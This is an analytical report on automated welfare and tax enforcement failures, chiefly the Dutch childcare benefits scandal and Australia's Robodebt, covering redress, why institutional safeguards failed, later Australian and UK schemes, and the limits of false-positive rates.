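Both families in the example owe more than €3,000, so a fraud label from an official would automatically have triggered the second label. The authority used the size of the debt in place of evidence about the parent's intentions, although the debt was large mainly because the authority had reclaimed everything. According to Amnesty, the authority adopted the €3,000 threshold only to process thousands of payment-plan requests faster.

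Parents with this label could not repay in instalments, so the low-income family had to repay the entire €11,520 at once. Even spread over two years, the debt would have come to €480 a month, as much as the family's daycare contribution for a whole year. Some families could no longer pay their rent or mortgage and lost their homes. Parents who asked which document was missing, or what was wrong with the ones they had sent, often got no answer.

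The tax authority also kept a register of suspected fraud, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), until early 2020. It covered ordinary taxpayers as well as people on benefits, and an entry could be based on an unproven suspicion. The data protection authority later found the register unlawful. Being listed was separate from having a high risk score or the intent label, though the same parent could have all three.

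### How often the authority selected parents of foreign descent

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the national equality body, analysed all applications for childcare benefit in 2014 and 2018 and compared how often the authority acted against parents of foreign descent and those of Dutch descent. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* reports that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to face some form of supervision. The gaps were much wider for individual measures. In 2014 the risk model was eight times as likely to select people of foreign descent for further checks. They were seven times as likely to be labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence that year, and five times as likely in 2018.

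The institute looked at all the applications, so an unlucky sample cannot explain these differences. The citizenship indicator probably cannot explain the whole eightfold gap, because many people of foreign descent are Dutch citizens and the indicator added nothing to their scores. Other indicators, possibly income or type of household, may have worked as proxies, meaning that they looked neutral but were more common among people of foreign descent.

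The gap in the intent label may have a similar explanation. Low-income parents received more benefit and so had more to repay, which made them more likely to exceed the €3,000 threshold. If parents of foreign descent more often had low incomes, they would have received the label more often even though the threshold did not refer to origin. This effect would have added to whatever prejudice existed among officials who spoke of an "Antillean nest".

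The ratios do not measure how many errors each group made. In principle, a group could attract more checks because its applications contained more mistakes. The institute's chair, Jacobine Geel, said the results gave enough reason to suspect discrimination, but did not say the institute had proved it in every case. Geel said this suspicion shifts the burden of proof. A parent who complains of discrimination need not supply further evidence, and the tax authority has to show that it did not discriminate against that parent.

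### Was the algorithm to blame?

Amnesty's report *Xenophobic machines* has helped make the scandal a standard example of a harmful algorithm, but it describes the model as a "small but important" part of the affair and also blames harsh rules, false accusations and the failure to act on warnings. Other accounts give the algorithm a minor role or none. The journalist Jesse Frederik wrote in *De Correspondent* in 2020 of tens of thousands of victims and no culprits. In such accounts, the main causes were a political demand to stamp out fraud and a law that officials and judges read as requiring full repayment.

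The dates support the second explanation. The authority was wrongly pursuing parents years before it adopted the model in 2013, and it had taken a harsher approach to fraud from 2011. The mother in the Hague case described below faced reclaims from as early as 2007.

Without the model, the authority would still have investigated agencies and their clients, searched its database by nationality and sent out its mass letters, and the parents it caught would have owed just as much. If it had used the model with a proportional repayment rule, the family in the example would have ended up owing €288. Parents of foreign descent would still have faced more checks, and their payments would still have stopped during them. That is an injustice, and a few months without benefit can be serious for a family without savings.

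The repayment rule and the pursuit of fraud therefore account for more of the financial ruin than the model does. The model mainly determined who bore the risk, and the eightfold gap suggests that it did so very unequally. Removing it would not have ended unequal treatment, because officials also selected people by nationality without it. The causes also reinforced one another. A high score led an official to look for faults in a file, and under the all-or-nothing rule almost any fault was enough to reclaim the whole benefit.

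### Redress and the dispute over who is a victim

By the end of 2025, the state had completed the cases of 69,218 parents and recognised 43,753 of them, about 63 percent, as victims. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, each recognised parent receives 25 percent of the amount by which the authority disadvantaged them as compensation for material damage. For distress, they receive €500 for every half-year from the first bad news about their benefit until the redress decision. If the total is below the €30,000 minimum, the state makes up the difference.

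Suppose the low-income family first heard of its €11,520 debt ten years before the redress decision. It would be due €2,880 for material damage and €10,000 for distress. Even if the state also returned the full €11,520, the total would be €24,400, so the family would receive the €30,000 minimum. Ministers told the Tweede Kamer that about 60 percent of recognised parents received exactly €30,000, while the average was about €40,400 and almost 1,900 parents received more than €90,000.

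These payments had reached about €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the cost of redress up to then. Among other measures, the state has cancelled €1.06 billion in debts to public bodies, and a debt-relief organisation has paid off private debts for 15,502 parents, at an average of €13,921 each.

A flat minimum payment spares most parents from having to prove their losses, but it makes mistakes about who counts as a victim very expensive. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims. Its sources were seven people closely involved in the work and internal emails and memos, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Those parents would make up nearly half of all those recognised by the end of 2025, and at €30,000 each their payments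 would total at least €600 million. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, which delayed help for people the state had wronged.

Palmen called the NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. Much of the disagreement concerns parents who lost their benefit because the authority recorded no reply to its letters. If the authority never wrote, or never looked at what came back, the parent has a strong claim to be a victim. Records of outgoing and incoming post now exist, but Palmen argues that they show only that a standard letter was sent, not whether or how the parent responded. The records are still considered in objections, appeals and civil cases. Ceulemans (2026), in *Vragen van het lid Ceulemans (JA21) aan de staatssecretaris van Financiën*,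 asked about a judgment of 24 June 2026 in which a court relied on them to decide a claim by the children of a recognised victim.

The ministry's objection to the figure of 20,000 is reasonable, since proof that a letter was posted does not show that a parent ignored it. Settling the matter would require assessing every parent again, which Palmen has ruled out because it would alarm families and delay the whole operation. Nobody has to pay back their compensation. The number of recognised victims is therefore an administrative total and may differ a good deal from the number of people the authority wronged. Some of the roughly 14,740 parents recognised only at the full assessment may also owe their recognition to generous criteria rather than to a more careful review.

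Parents whose losses exceed the standard award can claim more. By June 2026 over 20,000 had done so, and the Ministerie van Financiën expected the total to reach about 26,000. Many had been waiting for a committee that would have needed at least another ten to twenty years to work through its cases, so the ministry is moving them to one of two faster procedures. In one, a foundation called SGH listens to the parent's account and uses it to estimate the damage. In the other, MijnHerstel, parents enter their losses on the ministry's website and can expect an offer after about a month, a third of the time SGH takes. Parents who find the standard amounts too low can ask for an individual calculation, but they must show that the benefit problems caused the loss.

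Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026) describes compensation through MijnHerstel as having got up to speed. But four in five parents choose SGH, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). In September SGH was completing about 300 cases a month and needed to complete at least 675 for the government's end-of-2027 target to remain achievable. The Council of State concluded in June that fines no longer gave the state an effective incentive to decide on time.

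### The Hague court's ruling on the children

The state has treated children mainly as members of a victim's family and given them their own fixed payments. On 25 November 2026 the district court in The Hague held that the state was also liable for the harm three children had suffered because the authority reclaimed their mother's benefits. She had received childcare benefit for eleven years. *Rechter oordeelt* (Van Arendonk, 2026) reports that the authority reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 over eight of those years and that the family lost its home twice. The mother later received almost €200,000 in compensation and needed all of it to pay off debts. Two of the children had received €8,000 each and the third €6,000.

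The state admitted liability to the mother but argued that it did not extend to her children. The court partly agreed, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. The rules the authority had broken in her case protect the parent who applies for the benefit and do not cover the kind of harm the children described. But the state also has an unwritten duty of care, and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child obliges it to weigh a child's interests in every decision that affects the child. The children depended on the family's income, and the authority could have foreseen how its reclaims would affect that income.

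The judges described a snowball effect. The authority demanded repayment and also deducted the mother's debts from new childcare benefit and from her housing, healthcare and child allowances, so each reclaim left the family with less to live on while the next was already coming.

The ruling does not make the state liable to every child affected by the scandal. The court called the case exceptional because the reclaims were so large and went on for so many years. It has not yet set damages, and doing so will be difficult because there are signs that other problems in the family also harmed the children. The court will hold a further hearing on how the case proceeds, and has urged both sides to try to settle first.

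## Why the safeguards failed in both countries

The mother in the Hague case faced reclaims from 2007, but a court did not hold the state liable for the harm they caused her children until 2026. Many people could have intervened sooner. Both countries had government lawyers, officials who handled individual files, appeal bodies, an ombudsman and a privacy regulator, and nearly all of them came across the problem while it was still growing.

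### Legal advice before launch

A legal check before launch should stop a government from adopting an unlawful method, and in Australia lawyers raised the problem in time. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the Department of Human Services proposed income averaging in late 2014 to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy. That department's in-house lawyers replied that averaging might be inconsistent with the statute, which tied benefits to a person's actual income in each fortnight. Policy staff added that a debt calculated by averaging might be wrong.

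In February 2015 officials told ministers in a written brief that the scheme would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed the brief on 20 February and agreed that the departments should work on the necessary legislation. Eleven days later, the draft proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was required. Its drafters did not mention averaging and wrote, falsely, that the department would assess income the same way as before.

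The commission did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought the plan had changed in those eleven days. Officials still intended to carry out 866,857 reviews, and the expected gross savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. Without averaging, staff would have had to establish each person's earnings, which would have cost far more. Asking parliament to permit averaging was also unattractive, because the new law would have had to change the basis on which people had received their benefits years earlier.

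Later advice was no more effective. When the scheme drew public criticism in early 2017, an in-house lawyer at the Department of Social Services wrote, without citing a statute or case, that officials could act on averaged income "as a last resort" if a person supplied nothing else. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz told the department in a draft advice that averaging had no proper legal basis, but the department never asked the firm to finalise the advice. The government changed course only after its Solicitor-General reached the same conclusion in September 2019, while a court case was pending.

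In the Netherlands, a legal opinion would probably have approved the all-or-nothing rule, since the courts accepted it for years. Legal advice might have helped more with the risk model, since the data protection authority later found that the tax authority had no legal basis for using nationality as it did.

### Testing before launch

Australia ran a pilot and a manual version of Robodebt in 2015, then a limited online release in July 2016. It began the full rollout that September without properly evaluating the earlier stages. The software sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. It also failed to match some employers' names, so it counted the same earnings twice. Nobody had tested the screens with the people who would use them, a step the department had planned for 2017.

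Better testing would have caught these faults, but the department already had the most important result from its 2015 pilots, in which only about 40 percent of people made contact after receiving a letter. The other 60 percent would get an averaged debt by default, whatever they had earned. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those in the online scheme. The share was higher than the pilots implied, partly because some people who logged on confirmed the annual total on the screen. The total was correct, and nobody had warned them that the system would then spread it over the year.

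A software test checks whether a program does what its designers specified. Robodebt's designers had specified averaging, so even a program without faults would have produced false debts. To detect them, the department would have had to get the payslips for a sample of averaged debts and work out what each person owed.

The Dutch risk model posed a similar difficulty. Its developers could compare its scores with officials' past decisions, but those decisions contained mistakes. Testing for unequal treatment would have required a comparison by descent, which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights made only after the tax authority had shut the model down.

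### Human review of single cases

An official who reads a file can notice things a program was not designed to consider, such as that a person clearly had no job in the second half of the year. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes how the Australian department gradually removed this check until it was sending debt notices without any review.

Robodebt recipients could not easily get a person to review their debts. Staff who designed the letters left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would have to reply online, and managers told compliance officers to send callers back to the website. Community Legal Centres Australia notes that when demand for help rose anyway, the department hired temporary staff who lacked the knowledge to deal with it. Some officers refused to review a debt without payslips or bank statements from years earlier, although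 the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months.

The Dutch authority kept its reviewers but had them search whole files for faults without knowing why a file had been flagged, and almost any fault was enough to count against the parent. More reviewers working the same way would have found more faults, such as missing signatures. To protect parents, reviewers would have needed permission to dismiss trivial faults.

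### Complaints and internal warnings

A rise in complaints is often the first sign that a new system is going wrong, and under Robodebt it came almost at once. The last part of the limited release included about 1,000 people, after which the department scaled up to 20,000 letters a week. By December 2016 newspapers were reporting many debts that were demonstrably wrong. That month the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the minister for human services and identified the main defects: averaging gave wrong results, old pay records were hard to obtain, and the department added penalties without establishing that it had reached the person. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in the department, also warned her superiors in early 2017.

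The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by then, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it. Ministers instead used the media to attack critics and insisted that the system had not changed.

This decision affected most of the people Robodebt reached. The Australian Government's response to the commission cites 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 in the programme's two later phases, so about four in five reviews came after the defects were public knowledge. The share of harm done in that period may not be exactly the same, because not every review ended in a debt and the department changed the process along the way. The figures still suggest that heeding the complaints would have prevented most of the harm.

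The best-known Dutch warning came from inside the tax authority. In March 2017 the Council of State, the highest court for most disputes between citizens and the government, ruled that the authority had wrongly stopped benefits in the Eindhoven childminding case. That month Palmen, then a legal specialist at the authority and now the state secretary for redress, advised her superiors in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. They did not follow it, and the memo became public only in October 2020, during a parliamentary inquiry.

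Taylor and Palmen both reported to people who would have had to admit a costly mistake, and neither could force an answer. The Royal Commission's recommendations on consulting front-line staff address part of this problem. But a better feedback channel would not have helped much in either case, because Taylor's and Palmen's warnings had been received.

### Appeals and courts

An appeal body should correct the individual decision and, if the same error keeps appearing, make the agency change its practice. Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal corrected individual decisions but did not change the agency's practice. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. He made several such rulings that year, as did other members.

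The tribunal's first tier heard these cases and did not publish its social security decisions. The department could have appealed to the second tier, whose decisions were public, but it did not, and so avoided a published ruling that lawyers could have cited in other cases. The person who had challenged the averaged debt no longer owed it, but officials kept using averaging for everyone else. The department could reasonably have appealed if it thought the tribunal had misread the law, but otherwise it should have applied the ruling to similar cases.

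Losing individual cases also cost the department little. The averaged debts came to about A$4,070 each, so losing a thousand appeals and cancelling those debts in full would have cost it about A$4 million, or 0.2 percent of the A$1.763 billion it claimed. Applying the tribunal's reasoning to all averaged debts would have cost it the whole sum.

A court case finally changed the rule, though the department nearly avoided that too. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought a first test case in early 2019 for Madeleine Masterton, a nurse. The department recalculated her debt, reduced it to zero and argued that the court had nothing left to decide. The service then brought a case for Deanna Amato, which the Commonwealth conceded in November 2019. A public Federal Court declaration about what the law required was very hard to confine to one person, unlike a first-tier ruling.

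In the Netherlands, by contrast, the Council of State upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the benefits law, so parents lost their appeals. Each ruling confirmed to the tax authority and the lower courts that the practice was lawful.

On 23 October 2019, five weeks before the Amato declaration, the Council of State reversed its position and held that the tax authority could award benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had actually paid. The authority also had to consider whether full recovery was proportionate. Parliament had not changed the relevant law in the meantime, which suggests the court could have read it this way much earlier.

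In DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, argues that the law did not oblige the tax authority to reclaim €10,000 because a parent could not account for €10, and that the courts did not have to approve it. Aleid Wolfsen, who chaired the data protection authority, accused the judges of taking part in discrimination by failing to notice that the cases largely concerned people with dual nationality.

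Marseille's criticism is easier to support, since proportionality was an issue in all these appeals. Wolfsen's depends on what the judges could see. They decided one case at a time, usually on a missing payment or document, and a parent's nationality might not have come up. Still, a court that hears hundreds of similar appeals might have asked who was bringing them. The judges may also have had incomplete files. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for many of the parents, said the tax office had broken the law by withholding documents. In its own review, published later that week, the Council of State conceded that it had kept to its strict approach for too long.

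### Ombudsmen

An ombudsman can look for a fault that runs through many cases, which a court deciding a single appeal may never see. In early 2017, Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an inquiry into Robodebt, including whether it was legal. The Department of Social Services gave the Ombudsman the new in-house advice supporting income averaging but withheld the 2014 advice against it.

When the Ombudsman's staff pressed for any earlier advice, senior officials handed it over and said that the Department of Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct the tax office's figures, and that this had resolved the legal concern. This was untrue, because the original plan had already included that opportunity. The Royal Commission added that the explanation made no sense, because a chance to correct the figures does not make averaging lawful when the person does not respond.

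The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 recommended clearer letters and more help for recipients but did not find the scheme unlawful. Ministers then cited the report to defend the scheme. The departments bear most of the blame for misleading the inquiry, but the Ombudsman's staff had two pieces of legal advice and could see that they conflicted. The inquiry may even have done harm, because critics now had to explain why an independent investigator had let the scheme continue.

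The Dutch National Ombudsman was much more direct, calling on the tax authority to compensate the Eindhoven families in his August 2017 report on their case. But he could not order it to pay, and the families received their first compensation only in December 2019. Other parents whose childcare agencies had come under suspicion waited even longer.

### Privacy regulators

Both schemes used personal data that people had supplied for another purpose, so a privacy regulator could have questioned the schemes without deciding whether anyone owed money. In Australia, the protocol for matching tax and benefit records required officials to destroy data they had used or did not need, but they kept it indefinitely. IAPP also reports that, in the Royal Commission's view, the agencies may have broken privacy rules by not properly informing people before exchanging their data. According to *RoboDebt Royal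 Commission Findings*, the commission's report was damning about both the Ombudsman and the national privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner.

The Dutch data protection authority made stronger findings, but late. In July 2020 it concluded that the tax authority had processed applicants' nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this in December 2021, and another €3.7 million in April 2022 over the fraud register. By the time it issued the fines, the risk model and the register were out of use and the government had fallen.

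The two fines total less than 0.1 percent of the €6.9 billion that redress had cost by the end of 2025. They also moved money from one part of the state to another, so they are unlikely to have deterred anybody. An order in 2014 to stop using nationality would have helped parents far more than either fine.

### Why the warnings did not add up

In both countries the harmful practice continued for years after someone with relevant knowledge had objected to it. The delays below run from each warning to November 2019 for averaging, and to October 2019 for the all-or-nothing rule.

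| Warning | Date | Time until the practice ended |
|---|---|---|
| Australian in-house legal advice | Late 2014 | About 5 years |
| ACOSS letter to the minister | December 2016 | Almost 3 years |
| Carney's first tribunal ruling | March 2017 | 2 years 8 months |
| Palmen's memo | March 2017 | 2 years 7 months |
| Dutch Ombudsman's report | August 2017 | 2 years 2 months |
| Clayton Utz's draft advice | August 2018 | 1 year 3 months |

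The government agencies could treat each warning as a separate matter. A successful appeal settled one case, and a critical report on one childminding agency applied only to that agency's clients. To get a debt corrected through the tribunal, a person had to know about it, doubt it, find the documents and appeal. The next person had to do the same, usually without knowing that others had already won.

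Those in charge also measured success by money. Robodebt's managers had promised A$1.1 billion from a fixed number of reviews, and the Dutch fraud team had to recover enough to cover its own cost. By this measure, a false debt that someone pays without protest counts as a success, just as a real one does. If many people do not reply to the letters, the apparent savings grow. An agency that counted errors would have had to investigate those people first, because it knew least about them.

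The Australian department had figures that should have worried it, such as the 60 percent of people who did not respond in the pilots, but nobody had set targets for them. The commission has since recommended that officials document the assumptions behind any promised savings and give the finance department the supporting data to test them. This would expose some inflated forecasts, but somebody would still have to measure how many of the resulting debts were wrong after launch.

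### What became of the Royal Commission's recommendations

The Australian government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, some of them only in principle. The commission counts 57, including a further recommendation to end the automatic secrecy of Cabinet documents. Within a year of its response, the government had fully implemented 28, according to its *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms*.

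Several of these changes correspond closely to what went wrong. Proposals to Cabinet must now state whether they need a change in the law and whether the Australian Government Solicitor, a central legal office, has agreed with any legal advice. Officials may no longer disregard legal advice on the grounds that it is still a draft. The new Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal, must publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law, so a ruling like Carney's should no longer go unpublished.

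A recommendation can count as implemented even if the government has changed it. The commission wanted the legal advice itself to accompany each proposal. In its *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024), the Australian Government prefers a short summary, which is easier to read and, in its view, more useful to ministers. But Robodebt reached Cabinet with a short, false statement of the legal position. Ministers who had received the 2014 advice itself could have seen that it contradicted that statement.

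The recommendations that would most restrict automated screening were all unfinished in November 2024, including common rules for automated decisions, a body to audit them, a six-year limit on old debts and a pause in recovery during disputes. In Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on*, Charmaine Crowe of ACOSS acknowledges that the Ombudsman has since gained stronger powers. But she says that there is still no time limit on debts, and that the agency keeps recovering a disputed debt unless the person asks it to stop. This default again disadvantages people who do not know what to ask for.

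The common rules still did not exist in September 2026, when the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney introduced a bill to create them. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government has tasked the attorney-general with developing a framework.

The absence of such safeguards also affects aged care in Australia. On 26 October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the tool the government uses to decide how much support older people receive at home. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), assessors cannot legally override the tool's result, even if they consider it clinically inappropriate. The health department pointed to 22,000 live trials, but these tested earlier versions of the tool under earlier legislation.

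The Ombudsman also found that the department had not followed the commission's recommendations on explaining and auditing automated decisions. The investigation did not establish how often the tool is wrong, so its findings are evidence of a missing safeguard but not yet of widespread harm. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional cases in January 2027.

### The return of penalties for job seekers

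The Targeted Compliance Framework is the clearest test of whether Australia has repaired its safeguards. Under this scheme, unemployed people can lose their benefit if they miss appointments, job applications or other compulsory tasks. A largely automated system has administered it since 2018. Even a short interruption to payments is serious, because the usual benefit is already below the estimated poverty line of A$978 a fortnight for a single adult.

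Until 2022, officials had to reduce or cancel the benefit of anyone who persistently missed these tasks without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then gave them a choice, so they had to consider the person's circumstances before deciding. Nobody changed the computer system to match. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) concludes that the system kept cancelling payments automatically, and therefore unlawfully, for 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024.

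As in Robodebt, the law required attention to the individual, and the software did not allow for it. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that staff had assumed the team drafting the new law knew how the automated system worked. Quality checks at both responsible agencies also missed the problem. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) paused these cancellations in July 2024 but did not tell the Ombudsman until late November.

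Some things went better than before. The department stopped the practice without waiting for a court, reported itself to the Ombudsman, and received a public finding that its actions were contrary to law. By October 2025 it had paid more than A$870,000 to over 600 people, according to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures*.

On 26 October 2026 DEWR resumed two other penalties. It can again suspend the benefit of someone who refuses suitable work, and cancel a suspended benefit if the person does not take the steps required to restore it within four weeks. The department had paused these cancellations in September 2024 after finding that the system did not follow the law. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* traces the fault to December 2020 and states that the system now uses the correct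 dates to count the four weeks and sends the required notices.

It is less clear how far a person is involved. *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) describes the returning penalties as automated. *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) says the system can cancel a payment "without human oversight". The centre campaigns against all such penalties. DEWR has not specified whether an official decides each case. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, DEWR's head, Simon Duggan, promised human involvement in key decisions, but he was discussing the penalties that remain paused. DEWR expects to bring those penalties back in early 2027, including the kind the Ombudsman found unlawful.

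Even if the four weeks are counted correctly, the penalty falls on people who do not respond, whatever their reason, as it did in Robodebt. Five organisations on the department's advisory group opposed resuming payment cancellations. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026), they report that callers to the helpline routinely wait more than three hours, and that the department cancelled over 80,000 payments in a single year before the pause.

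Economic Justice Australia, one of the five, estimates that about 310,000 people had payments cancelled illegally. That is over 300 times the Ombudsman's count of 964, which covers only one type of cancellation over 27 months. No court or ombudsman has confirmed the larger estimate. If it is even roughly right, officials have so far examined only a small share of the cases.

DEWR also restarted these penalties before completing a safeguard required by law. Legislation from 2022 requires the department's secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework, a set of rules on the use of technology in employment services. The Ombudsman found in 2025 that the secretary had not done so. The department consulted on a draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses when the cancellations resumed.

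### The Dutch algorithm that offers help

The Dutch benefits service, Dienst Toeslagen, still uses an algorithm that its auditors have criticised, Persoonlijk begeleiden ("personal guidance"), though this one is meant to help parents. Since 2022 it has flagged parents who may have to repay a large amount of childcare benefit because they have not reported a change in their income or household, so that the service can offer them a personal adviser before the debt grows. According to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), which draws on reporting by the newspaper de Volkskrant, more than 1,800 parents had accepted such help by June 2024. The algorithm had identified most of them.

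This is a sensible use of a risk score. If the algorithm is wrong about a parent, the parent usually gets an unnecessary offer of help and can decline it, whereas the old risk model suspended the parent's payments. Early help also addresses a weakness of paying benefits in advance, and might have spared some families in the scandal a large debt.

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines government spending and administration, nonetheless found serious flaws in May 2025. It worried most that information parents share with an adviser could end up in supervision or fraud investigations. Advisers kept notes of their conversations, and colleagues who look for abuse of benefits could read them. Dagblad010 mentions no case in which anyone used the notes against a parent.

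As of December 2026, the service had also not entered the algorithm in the government's public register, so outsiders cannot check how it works or whom it tends to select. Parents have particular reason to want this information because of what the same organisation did with an earlier score. Parents with the most to sort out may be the least willing to accept help if they suspect that an adviser's notes may reach a fraud investigator.

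## What a false-positive rate measures and what it leaves out

Robodebt's managers counted reviews completed and money claimed, but not the debts that were wrong. An agency that wants to count such mistakes will usually start with its tool's false-positive rate, the share of valid claims that the tool flags. The rate is a fair way to compare two tools on the same claims, but it is much less useful for predicting how many people a tool will harm, or how badly.

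### From a rate to a number of people

Suppose an agency screens N claims. Let p be the base rate (the share of claims that are invalid), f the false-positive rate, and s the detection rate, meaning the share of invalid claims that the tool flags. Then:

wrong flags = N × (1 − p) × f

right flags = N × p × s

share of flags that are wrong = (1 − p)f / ((1 − p)f + ps)

The table applies these formulas to a million claims, with a tool that detects 80 percent of the invalid ones.

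| Base rate | False-positive rate | Wrong flags | Right flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9,900 | 8,000 | 55% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 990 | 8,000 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 999 | 800 | 56% |
| 20% | 1% | 8,000 | 160,000 | 5% |

If 1 percent of claims are invalid, there are 99 valid claims for every invalid one. A system that catches 90 percent of invalid claims and has a false-positive rate of 1 percent, meaning it flags 1 percent of valid claims, will then be wrong in more than half of its flags. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent greatly reduces the share of wrong flags. But if only 0.1 percent of claims are invalid, more than half of the flags are wrong again.

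A tool can also have a low false-positive rate because it flags few claims. A lottery that picked 1 percent of all claims at random would have a false-positive rate of 1 percent. If the base rate were also 1 percent, 99 percent of its flags would be wrong.

A British pilot scheme in 2024 nearly matched the case in the first row of the table. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax office, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, and a parent who moves abroad usually loses it. HMRC gave the Home Office, the interior ministry, the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office compared them with airline passenger records and told HMRC which claimants appeared to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more.

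*HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2026) gives the outcome of the 4,183 matches HMRC investigated. HMRC found 2,245 of these people ineligible. It confirmed the other 1,938 as eligible or dropped their cases because payroll records showed they still worked in the UK. The matching therefore had a false-positive rate of about 1 percent (1,938 of some 198,000 valid claims), but 46 percent of the matches were wrong. Even if every match had been wrong, the false-positive rate would have been only about 2 percent.

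HMRC used the smaller proportion, estimating that the eligible people caught by its enquiries would amount to less than 1 percent of all recipients. It expected them to face a small administrative burden. When the scheme later went wrong, a spokesperson told The Detail, for its article *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*, that it affected "a very small number of Child Benefit claimants". This was true as a share of 6.9 million families, but if HMRC had screened all of them and got the same results as in the pilot, it would have wrongly matched about 67,000.

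### A check that HMRC dropped after the pilot

An error rate measured in a pilot applies to the procedure the pilot used, including its data, checks and staff. HMRC changed all three before expanding the scheme in August 2025.

During the pilot, experienced compliance staff searched the payroll system, Pay As You Earn (PAYE), before contacting anyone. If a person still had a job in the UK, HMRC opened no enquiry and kept paying. This removed 527 of the 4,183 matches. HMRC had meant to use similarly experienced staff for the expansion, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary workers. In May 2025, a workshop of operational and policy staff decided to move the check to the end of the enquiry, after HMRC had suspended the family's payments, because reading the payroll records takes judgement.

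Ministers told parliament in one answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*, that the check had been "inadvertently omitted", but in a written answer of 19 November (UK Parliament, 2025) that HMRC had excluded it to streamline the process. The National Audit Office's account of the workshop supports the second explanation. Staff deliberately left out the check, but nobody formally assessed the risks of doing so, and no single senior official was responsible for the scheme.

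In another change, this one accidental, the Home Office searched five years of travel records instead of the 12 months used in the pilot, so a parent could come under suspicion for an absence that ended before the child was born. HMRC noticed only after the expansion had begun, because the proportion of claimants matched was about the same as before. That proportion does not measure whether the flags are correct.

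Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended the family's payments in each case. It told the auditors that it used no automated decision-making and that its staff made each decision to suspend. People who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries) received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, while the pilot's form had 14 questions. At the end of October, HMRC stopped opening enquiries and ran a simplified payroll check on its existing cases, which led it to reinstate 5,327 families automatically, or 22 percent of the total. Under the pilot's procedure, most of these families would probably never have received a letter.

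HMRC's chief executive reported the later results to parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026). By 27 July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of the suspended claimants as eligible and about 9,300 as ineligible. Eligible people made up 61 percent of the completed suspensions, compared with 39 percent in the pilot. Based on the auditors' April data, the figure would have been just under 50 percent if HMRC had first run even the simplified payroll check, so dropping the check accounts for about half of the increase. Some of the rest may be due to the longer search period, and some to a change in how people could prove their eligibility, which affected the count.

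HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026. It restored the payroll check, added ferry and Channel Tunnel records, and gave people a month to answer before suspending payments. Of the roughly 650 cases it had closed by late July, almost half were ineligible. HMRC now plans to lengthen the search period again, with safeguards for absences that came before the claim, and it will need to measure the error rate again when it does.

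### Errors that fall on the same people

An overall false-positive rate is an average, and the rate for some groups may be much higher. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 10,000 of a million valid claims, or 1 percent. If one group filed 50,000 of those claims and the tool flagged 5,000 of them, the group's false-positive rate is 10 percent. The other 5,000 wrong flags come from the remaining 950,000 claims, a rate of about 0.5 percent. A valid claim from the group is therefore about 19 times as likely to be flagged as a valid claim from anyone else.

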